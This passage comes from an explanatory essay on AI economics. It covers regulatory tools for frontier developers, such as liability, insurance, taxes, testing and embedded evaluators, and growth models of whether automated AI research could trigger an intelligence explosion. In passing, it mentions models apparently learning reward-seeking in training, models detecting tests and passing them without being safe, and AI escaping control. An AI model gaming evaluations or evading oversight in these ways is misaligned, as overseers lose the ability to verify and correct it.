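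A capped developer would shift its effort away from whatever the agreement limited, much as Holmström and Milgrom's teacher shifted her hours to whatever the school rewarded. If that effort went into reinforcement learning, AI could advance just as fast and also become less safe, because some models appear to learn to seek reward at that stage of training.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down, and would include it in a larger set of measures. That seems right, because a limit that slows progress somewhat is useful if it buys time for safety work. But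 developers shouldn't treat a model under the limit as safe.

Publishing the figures may also have a drawback. Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, though he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. In the 2013 model, two evenly matched teams become more dangerous when they learn how close they are. But developers can't trust each other to respect a limit if nobody outside can check, so an agreement needs a way to verify compliance without showing everyone who is ahead and by how much.

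### Making developers pay for the risk

A shared limit addresses the race between developers, but fixing the externality requires making the developer in the first example take the other $9,900 billion into account.

Liability does this by making a company pay for the harm it causes. A developer that had to pay for the whole disaster would spend $4.6 billion on safety, the amount society wants. But the developer is worth only $100 billion, which it would lose in the disaster anyway. Liability would bankrupt it without adding to its loss, so its safety spending would stay at zero. Liability works much better for harms that a company can afford to pay for, such as injuries to some users of a faulty medical chatbot.

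Compulsory insurance covers harm that the company could not pay for itself. Suppose the developer must buy cover for $900 billion of harm to others, and the insurer sets the premium according to the risk. The developer then acts as if it would lose $1,000 billion and spends $2.3 billion on safety. This is half of what would be best for society, but it cuts the risk by nine tenths, to 0.1%. The insurer would need enough capital to pay, and it would have to estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. If it charged every developer the same premium, the premium would give them no reason to be careful.

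A tax avoids the problem of bankruptcy because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. If the government charged the developer for the expected harm to others, it would again choose to spend $4.6 billion on safety, and the tax would come to about $1 billion. The tax has to depend on how safe the system is, because a flat tax on computing power might slow the race but wouldn't make a developer spend more on safety for a given system. The government also has to know the risk. If it believed every risk was a tenth of its true size, the developer would spend only $2.4 billion. Developers would also try to look safe in whatever way the tax assessor measured.

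### Waiting and testing

When nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, it may be better to wait and find out before adopting it. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2023) study this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. For example, a technology might have a 10% chance of being dangerous and, if safe, bring in 10 a year for two years in each of two industries. Waiting a year would reveal whether it is dangerous. In one industry, a dangerous version would do irreversible damage of 200. Adopting it at once is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2, and waiting a year is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so society should wait. In the other industry, the damage would be only 50, so adopting at once is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 50 = 13. That is more than the 9 from waiting, so society should go ahead.

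Companies that ignore the damage would adopt the technology immediately in both industries. A single tax can't correct this. The technology earns 10 a year in each industry, so a tax high enough to delay the dangerous use would delay the other one too. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that uniform rules across industries help but are generally not enough. In their model, the best approach is to adopt the technology gradually, usually at an increasing pace. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

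The case for delay depends on how society learns about harms. In the example, a year's wait revealed the danger without anyone using the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Joshua Gans (2024) shows that if people discover harms mainly through use, it is generally better to adopt AI faster, especially if they can withdraw it again. This suggests that limited use is a better way to learn about risks such as bad medical advice than about loss of control, because people can't withdraw a system that has escaped.

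A government could also require tests before release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2023) finds that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing achieves the best outcome by itself. If testing is cheap, combining compulsory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm they might do. Tests can stop the release of systems whose damage would bankrupt their developer, and liability gives the developer a reason to reduce the harms it can afford to pay for. But this works only if the tests find the danger, and a model that can detect a test may pass it without being safe.

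### Who does the checking?

Most of these remedies depend on somebody who understands the technology as well as its developers do. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2019 paper on cooperation, propose a market to supply this expertise. Governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them, and each AI company would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete for customers, so they would have a reason to hire experts and invent better and cheaper methods. Askell and colleagues think the approach could overcome government regulators' lack of information and slowness.

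A company choosing its own regulator may prefer a lenient one. The government is supposed to prevent this by cancelling the licences of regulators that get bad results, which works if bad results appear often, but not if they are rare disasters. A lax regulator that allowed a 1% risk of disaster every year would have a 74% chance of going 30 years without one, and would then look as good as a strict regulator. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods itself, which takes much of the expertise it lacked to begin with.

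Embedded evaluators work inside the company instead. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that governments sometimes place in banks. They would have access similar to an employee's, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. In principal-agent terms, they reduce what the company can hide. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei proposed a law that would require them, along with risk assessments, tests and audits, and would limit how fast companies let AI improve itself.

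Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal authority, these evaluators work inside Anthropic at its invitation. They can embarrass the company but can't order it to stop. An evaluator who wants to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient, as does a private regulator that wants to keep a customer. A law guaranteeing access would remove that pressure, as long as companies couldn't choose their evaluators.

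Evaluators could be especially useful for checking that developers keep to a shared limit. They could confirm compliance without publishing how close each developer was to the limit, so rivals would trust each other more without learning who was about to overtake whom. The companies or their governments would still have to agree on the limit, and somebody would need the power to act when an evaluator reported a violation.

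## When does growth theory predict that AI research would make growth explode?

The law that Amodei proposed would limit how fast companies let AI improve itself. Such a limit matters most if AI could otherwise improve itself very quickly. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, progress could keep slowing even with machines doing all the design work.

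### From Good to growth models

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early model, which Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose computing speeds double every two years, and digital researchers take over the work that keeps them doubling. After one doubling, the researchers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity, but a model can describe much of a rise before it breaks down. A bigger problem is that Solomonoff's model leaves out the growing number of researchers chip makers have needed to keep speeds doubling.

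In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI could get far ahead of the rest of the world by rewriting its own thinking. Hanson also thought growth could become much faster, but across the whole economy. He thought progress comes mostly from many small innovations that firms trade and copy, so no single project would get far ahead.

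The debate over an intelligence explosion had no formal model to test. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side write down a return-on-investment curve, showing how much ability an AI gains from the ability it puts into improving itself, and then use evidence such as Moore's Law, computer chess and human evolution to say which assumptions history had ruled out. Our ancestors' brains grew over evolutionary time, for example. Yudkowsky takes this to mean that extra brain size was becoming more valuable for survival and reproduction, probably because the brain's wiring had improved, rather than as a direct measure of how much intelligence a bigger brain provides. He asked economists to model intelligence itself rather than "technological acceleration", but most of their work since then has been about technological acceleration.

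### Three theories of growth

Growth theorists explain output in terms of labour $L$, capital $K$ (machines and buildings) and the level of technology $A$, which also stands for the stock of useful ideas.

In exogenous growth theory, technology improves at a steady rate that the theory doesn't explain. When the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less than the one before, so output per person can't keep growing without better technology. This changes if machines can do all the work. If each machine can build one more machine a year, their number doubles every year even with no new ideas, and if technology later lets each build two, their number triples every year. A shortage of land would slow this growth. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives a formula for this case. If land earns 5% of income and technology improves by 1% a year, output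 eventually grows by 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when machines can't replace workers and capital earns a third of income. This acceleration comes from automating production and doesn't depend on AI research.

Endogenous growth theory explains where ideas come from. In its simplest version, a fixed number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, and twice as many researchers produce twice the rate:

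$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L A,$$

where $\delta$ is how productive each researcher is. If AI could add researchers as technology improved, growth would explode. But the number of researchers has risen greatly over the past century, while technology has kept improving at about the same rate. Later versions of the theory therefore add something that holds growth back. Some experiments may have to follow one another, which would put a ceiling on growth however many researchers there are. Companies also invest in an invention because they expect to profit until somebody improves on it, and faster invention shortens that period.

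Because of this second effect, automating research might slow growth. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who in 2017 began the economic literature on AI improving itself, give an example in which innovation takes two stages. AI speeds up one stage, which shortens the monopoly that companies earn by succeeding at the other. Companies then invest less in the other stage, and overall growth falls.

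In semi-endogenous growth theory, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995, ideas drive growth but get harder to find, so steady growth requires ever more researchers. Most of the recent models of AI research start from this theory.

### The condition for an explosion

Jones's equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much research rises with the number of researchers. It is normally at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate of ideas,

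$$g=\delta L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

For $g$ to stay constant, $L^\lambda$ has to grow as fast as $A^\beta$. If the number of researchers grows at rate $n$, this requires $\lambda n=\beta g$, so

$$g=\frac{\lambda n}{\beta}.$$

With $\lambda/\beta=1/3$, a common estimate for the whole economy, a research workforce that grows by 3% a year produces 1% annual growth in ideas. If the workforce stops growing, the growth rate of ideas falls towards zero.

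Now suppose AI supplies all the researchers. Let $C$ be the amount of computing power and $A$ the efficiency of the software, so that $L=CA$. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If a day of expert research takes 500,000 tokens, that is enough for 20 million researchers, and software twice as efficient would support 40 million on the same chips. This assumes that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current models. Substituting $L=CA$ into the growth rate gives

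$$g=\delta C^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

With $C$ fixed, whether growth explodes depends on the sign of $\lambda-\beta$. Doubling $A$ doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies research effort by $2^\lambda$, but also makes further proportional progress $2^\beta$ times harder. If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the model reaches a singularity after $1/[(\lambda-\beta)g_0]$ years, where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero, even though AI does all the research.

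Chan and colleagues average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives $\lambda=1.40$ and $\beta=1.01$. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and software quality in the model becomes infinite less than two months later. They treat the infinity as a point where the model fails.

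The estimate of 1.40 for $\lambda$ is odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve. If $\lambda$ were 1 and the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The ratio is also uncertain, and in two of the three fields its 90% range includes values below 1, where progress would fade. Computing power grew quickly during the years that supplied the data, so the estimates may also count as software progress some gains that needed more chips.

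### Why the whole economy is different

The ratio of one third for the whole economy is far below the threshold. Trammell and Korinek work out what happens if AI takes over all research but people still have to make everything else. The number of AI researchers then depends on how many machines the economy can afford, so research effort grows with output, at rate $g+n$, where $n$ is now the growth rate of the population. Replacing $n$ with $g+n$ in the earlier formula gives $g=\lambda n/(\beta-\lambda)$. With the population growing by 1% a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology from 0.33% to 0.5%. Technology could grow much faster at first, while the computing power used for research increased rapidly, but this would not last unless AI also learned to do the rest of the work.

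AI researchers might be more productive than estimates based on human researchers imply. The average ability of human researchers may have fallen as more people went into research, whereas a developer can copy its best model millions of times. One estimate that corrects for this fall puts the ratio at about 0.6, which is still below 1.

Aghion, Jones and Jones considered AI that helps with both production and research. Suppose output rises with capital to the power $\alpha$, and research rises with capital to the power $\xi$. Better technology raises output, output pays for more capital, and capital speeds up research. As Trammell and Korinek present the result, growth explodes if

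$$\frac{\xi}{1-\alpha}>\beta.$$

If $\beta$ is 3 and both exponents are one third, the left side is only 0.5. It exceeds 3 when both exponents exceed three quarters. In this model, growth can therefore explode while people still do a fair amount of the work, because production and research reinforce each other.

### Davidson's network of feedback loops

Some fields have much better returns to research than the economy as a whole. Semiconductor efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce behind it, which suggests a ratio of 5 if chip makers got no help from discoveries elsewhere. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models research in several connected sectors. With $\lambda$ set to 1, it uses a $\beta$ of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the wider economy.

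Technology in one sector can speed up research in another. For example, better chips can run more AI researchers, who can then improve software. Higher output also pays for more research, which raises output further. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simplified version of the model shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI labour rises by 1%. If AI does a share $f$ of the research in a sector, research effort there rises by about $f$%, and the sector's technology eventually improves by $f/\beta$%. Each 1% improvement in software or hardware adds another 1% to AI labour. Since $\beta$ is 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, the initial 1% rise leads to a further rise in AI labour of $f$% through software and $5f$% through hardware.

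The wider economy contributes by paying for more chips. If AI does a share $f$ of general research, a 1% increase in AI labour raises technology by $f/3.1$%. Output rises by about 1.5 times as much, or $0.48f$%, because a richer economy also builds more capital (assuming capital earns a third of income). If AI also does a share $f$ of ordinary production, output rises by another $f$%. The total return from the economy is therefore about $1.48f$. Growth explodes if all the returns add up to more than 1, since every 1% of extra AI labour then leads to more than 1% again.

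| What AI does | Return through software | Return through hardware | Return through the economy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research, nothing else | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 13.4% of everything | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 1.32 |

This version reproduces Davidson and colleagues' thresholds of roughly 13% automation everywhere, or 20% in hardware research alone. Most of the return in the 13% case comes through hardware, so the threshold depends heavily on the 0.2 figure. If the true figure were 0.5, the thresholds would rise to about 22% everywhere, or 50% in hardware research alone.

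With a $\beta$ of 1, fully automating software research alone produces steady growth, exactly at the threshold for an explosion. Growth would explode with a $\beta$ of 0.9 and fade with a $\beta$ of 1.1, and nobody has measured $\beta$ precisely enough to tell these apart. But even a little automation elsewhere pushes the total above 1, which is the case Davidson and colleagues simulate. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, their model reaches a singularity within six years.

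They calibrated the simulation to trends in AI progress, but it takes the automation as given, so it doesn't predict when AI will be able to do all software research. Growth can reach infinity only if research also keeps producing gains at every level of technology and no physical limit stops it. Tasks that AI can't do would slow growth, though Davidson and colleagues find that it still explodes if automation advances fast enough. A share of 13% means that 1% more AI labour raises useful research by 0.13%, which requires more than AI writing 13% of the code.

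The model bears on the old dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky. A company could run the software loop by itself, as Yudkowsky imagined, but the hardware and economic loops need chip factories, suppliers and paying customers, which is closer to Hanson's picture. On these figures, the software loop probably can't make growth explode without some contribution from the other loops, though it could at a company with a slightly lower $\beta$ than the rest.

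### Growth without a singularity

Ord objects that these models treat two kinds of explosive growth as one. In an equation of the form $dA/dt=kA^r$, growth that outpaces every exponential always ends in a singularity. If $dA/dt=A\log A$, growth also eventually overtakes any exponential, but $A$ is still finite on every future date. This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of AI researchers.

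Rising growth rates don't show that a singularity is coming. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after that. If the rate kept rising this way, the measure would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months. It would be about 1,300 times as high after a year and 3 trillion times as high after two, but it would never reach infinity.

Ord considers this type of equation a fairly narrow possibility. He puts more weight on the time it takes to go once round the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time. A company has to finish building a better system before it can use it, whereas the models above assume that every improvement instantly speeds up the search for the next one. If $dA/dt=A^2$ and $A$ starts at 1, continuous feedback makes $A$ infinite at time 1. If the improvement arrives only at the end of each unit of time, $A$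 goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. That is extremely fast, but $A$ is still finite at any given date, because each step adds a finite amount and only a finite number of steps fit in before then.

A singularity is possible only if the steps get shorter. If $T_n$ is the time the $n$th trip round the loop takes and $\Delta A_n$ is how much it adds, Ord proves that there is a singularity exactly when

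$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}T_n \text{ is finite} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\Delta A_n \text{ is infinite.}$$

If the first trip around the loop takes six months, the next three months, the next six weeks and so on, infinitely many trips fit into a year, so $A$ reaches infinity even if each trip adds only 1. But if the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length has no limit, so there is no singularity however much each one adds. In Solomonoff's model the total is finite because his researchers speed up along with their computers. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time per trip could really shrink towards zero, since designing a new way to make chips can take decades and improving the main stage of training takes months.

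Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar conclusion with different mathematics. When ideas arrive at random times, an explosion is still certain if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$ and impossible otherwise. But any fixed delay before AI improvements feed back into research rules out a singularity. The number of doublings achieved eventually grows by a factor of $\lambda/\beta$ during each delay. With Chan and colleagues' figures, ten doublings would become about 14 after one delay and 19 after two. Efficiency would rise from about 1,000 times its original level to more than 500,000 times.

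The delay also affects Chan and colleagues' 17-month figure. The ninth doubling in their calculation takes only about 16 days, whereas a leading company's training run can last three months or more. To keep that pace, companies would have to fit several doublings into each new model or find improvements that don't require a new training run. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly upgrading an existing model as one possibility, but they don't know how much improvement this could produce.

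Ord expects progress in an explosion to speed up as machines replace people and the loop gets shorter, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off at some limit of data, hardware or algorithms. A singularity in a model is therefore a poor guide to where AI progress would end, though it might still describe the early acceleration well, which matters more for safety. Ord warns that even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year.

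### Efficiency and intelligence

In the equation $L=CA$, doubling $A$ doubles the number of researchers without changing their ability. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, because nothing in the model gets more intelligent. He sees it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. Chan and colleagues note that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. They also consider a version in which raising $A$ makes AI systems more capable instead of more numerous. To get the same equation, they have to assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

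Greater efficiency could also fail to produce general ability. AI has recently improved most at tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Even with unlimited computing power, a system trained on such tasks might not excel where its work can't be reliably scored. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that the rest of the economy needs. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones. AI research could therefore accelerate for some time without AI learning to run a hospital any faster, for example if there were too little data to train on.

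It isn't clear how to measure intelligence numerically. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady pace in Elo points, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether growth is faster than exponential can therefore depend on the scale. Some measures could even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, if a system's failure rate falls from one task in ten to one in a thousand, the number of tasks attempted per failure rises from ten to a thousand. If the system then stopped failing altogether, that number would be infinite, but its accuracy would only have risen from 99.9% to 100%. Ord thinks a widely used measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks that a system can complete, has the same weakness. A system that was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test could get an infinite score and still lack creativity or the ability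 to keep learning.

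## Do bottlenecks and the evidence so far point to an explosion?

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for running experiments. An AI that codes ten times as fast cuts the project to five and a half weeks. Even an AI that codes instantly would only double the project's speed, because the experiments still take five weeks. Bottlenecks like this are a major reason to doubt that automating AI research would make growth explode.

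### Complements and substitutes

Coding and experiments are complements in this project, meaning more of one is worth little without more of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a cost-minimising company will use about $\sigma$% more of it relative to the other. At $\sigma=0$, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the company spends a growing share of its budget on whichever gets cheaper.

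Economists often combine tasks with the formula

$$Y=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\Big)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $Y_i$ is how much of task $i$ gets done and $\alpha_i$ is how much it matters. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the inner exponent is negative, so an unlimited amount of one task only removes its term from the sum. The remaining tasks keep output finite. If AI makes tasks that account for a share $s$ of costs infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

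$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

When those tasks make up half of costs, the factor is 1.35 if $\sigma$ is 0.3, 2 if it is 0.5 (as in the project), and 8 if it is 0.75. If $\sigma$ is 1, there is no limit.

### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this formula to the United States with a $\sigma$ of 0.3. Software is about 2% of the economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by about 19%. They call the scarce tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Charles Jones has also pointed out that American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, even though a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s (Conversable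 Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across American private business, growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If 5% of tasks always needed people, making the rest infinitely productive would raise output by a factor of about 3.6. Growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

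These figures are preliminary and come from a March 2026 draft. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool what share of tasks machines had taken over each year, a step they call heroic. Their model also has a single research sector for the whole economy, so it can't represent AI research advancing faster than everything else.

Weak links may slow the benefits of AI more than the dangers. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to one link can cause large losses. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could still help someone hack the financial system.

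### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

The 13% automation threshold in the previous section assumes a $\sigma$ of 1 between tasks, which rules out bottlenecks. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important but argue that AI can offset them by taking over new tasks fast enough.

Suppose that in the ten-week project, AI takes over another tenth of the original working time each year and does that work instantly. The project goes twice as fast after five years, five times as fast after eight and ten times as fast after nine. After ten years it takes no time at all. Most of the gain comes at the end, so slow progress in the early years doesn't show that progress will stay slow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes the same argument about the economy. It calls slow automation one of the more compelling objections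 to explosive growth, because the gains could be spread over a long period, but argues that it is unlikely to prevent an explosion.

Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once the last weak links are gone. The disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, and whether some will always need people. AI research may be easier to fully automate than the whole economy, because so much of it happens on computers.

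### Returns to software research

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI did all software research on a fixed stock of chips. They estimate $r$, the number of times software doubles in quality each time the total research done on it doubles. This corresponds to the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ in the growth models, so progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1.

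Dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort gives a rough estimate of $r$. Across many kinds of algorithm, for example, efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an $r$ of 4. More careful estimates by the research group Epoch AI include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4) for image recognition.

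These figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, so Eth and Davidson raise them. They think each omission could as much as double $r$, and arrive at a range of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power and researchers in this scenario would not. These adjustments are judgments, and they are large enough to decide the answer. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the chance that the software loop alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50%.

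Progress could be very fast even without an explosion. Suppose software's first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in just under a year.

### Can researchers make up for scarce computing power?

If AI supplied millions of researchers but no new chips, the researchers might have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimate was based on how the companies changed their mix of the two in response to changes in relative prices.

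When Whitfill and Wu counted all the computing power used for research, they estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58. On that estimate, extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. But testing an idea at full scale takes more computing power as leading models grow. When they instead counted the number of full-scale experiments a company could run, they estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this estimate, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

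The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu applied one company's split of computing power between research and final training in one year to every company and year. That assumption nearly fixes the number of full-scale experiments, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful. Even perfect records would describe companies with human workforces, and substitution might work differently if research labour suddenly became thousands of times more abundant.

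Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if a company uses each efficiency gain to build a more powerful model, a full-scale experiment needs as much computing power as before. Chan and colleagues conclude that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way.

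### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's current strength, measuring AI ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On their figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by 0.065 points. Judging by engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, each point raises research productivity by about 9%, so 0.065 points raises it by 0.59%. This eventually improves algorithms by another 0.59%. Each pass through the loop therefore adds less than the one before, and the acceleration dies out. For the acceleration to continue, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

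This conclusion could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but one estimate they cite is tenfold. With that estimate, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the current 9% would be enough. The threshold could also be higher than they calculate. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of research achieves less and the threshold rises. The 9% figure is also weak, because people's own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity range from 1.4 times in one survey to about 4 times at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

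### Efficiency and capability

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts, like Chan and colleagues, that many mediocre researchers can replace one genius. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

Each of them limits research output $R$:

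$$R\le L+X \qquad\text{and}\qquad R\le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of human researchers, $X$ is the amount of AI labour measured in human researchers, and $\alpha$ is the share of tasks AI can do. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 900 more. Even if AI could do nearly every task, the company would have the equivalent of at most 1,000 researchers until AI became more efficient. If AI could do 90% of tasks and $\sigma$ were 0.5, then however efficient AI became, research could not exceed the equivalent of 10,000 researchers.

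For an explosion, both limits must rise fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios that must both exceed 1:

$$r_E=\frac{g_\nu}{g_R},\qquad r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}.$$

Here $g_\nu$, $g_R$ and $g_h$ are the growth rates of efficiency, research effort and AI's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes in half of its attempts. The evaluation group METR found that this horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The share of the horizon's growth due to better software is $s$, and $k$ describes how research hours are spread across short and long tasks. With Tadepalli's $k$ of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people. The conditions therefore depend on how fast automation is proceeding, which researchers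 can observe before it is complete.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions hold, though efficiency only narrowly meets its condition. Both held in 49% of simulations that varied the inputs over the ranges in published research, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and it is also harder to estimate. The slowest of the four estimates of efficiency growth in the calculation would make $r_E$ about 0.1, and the fastest about 1.4.

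The capability result holds under Jones and Tonetti's stronger bottlenecks, since replacing Tadepalli's $\sigma$ of 0.61 with their 0.3 still leaves $r_C$ at about 1.9. But the estimate of $k$ comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges is one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so an explosion could fail to happen even if both ratios are well above 1.

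### Measurements of AI doing AI research

One way to measure the loop is to estimate how much of the research AI already does. Favaro and Wright (2026), in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, divided Anthropic's work on its models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had taken over each one. Tadepalli notes that they published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

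A total of this kind measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Even if AI instantly did tasks that take up a quarter of a project's working time, the project would go at most a third faster. Repeated measurements would be more useful because they could test Tadepalli's model, whose central estimates imply that the work still needing people shrinks by about 72% every six months. If it shrank by less than about 31% every six months, with Tadepalli's other figures unchanged, the capability condition would fail.

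According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, which speeds up its work, though AI can't yet develop its own successor without people. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress because AI may write more code than a task needs and faster coding doesn't shorten experiments.

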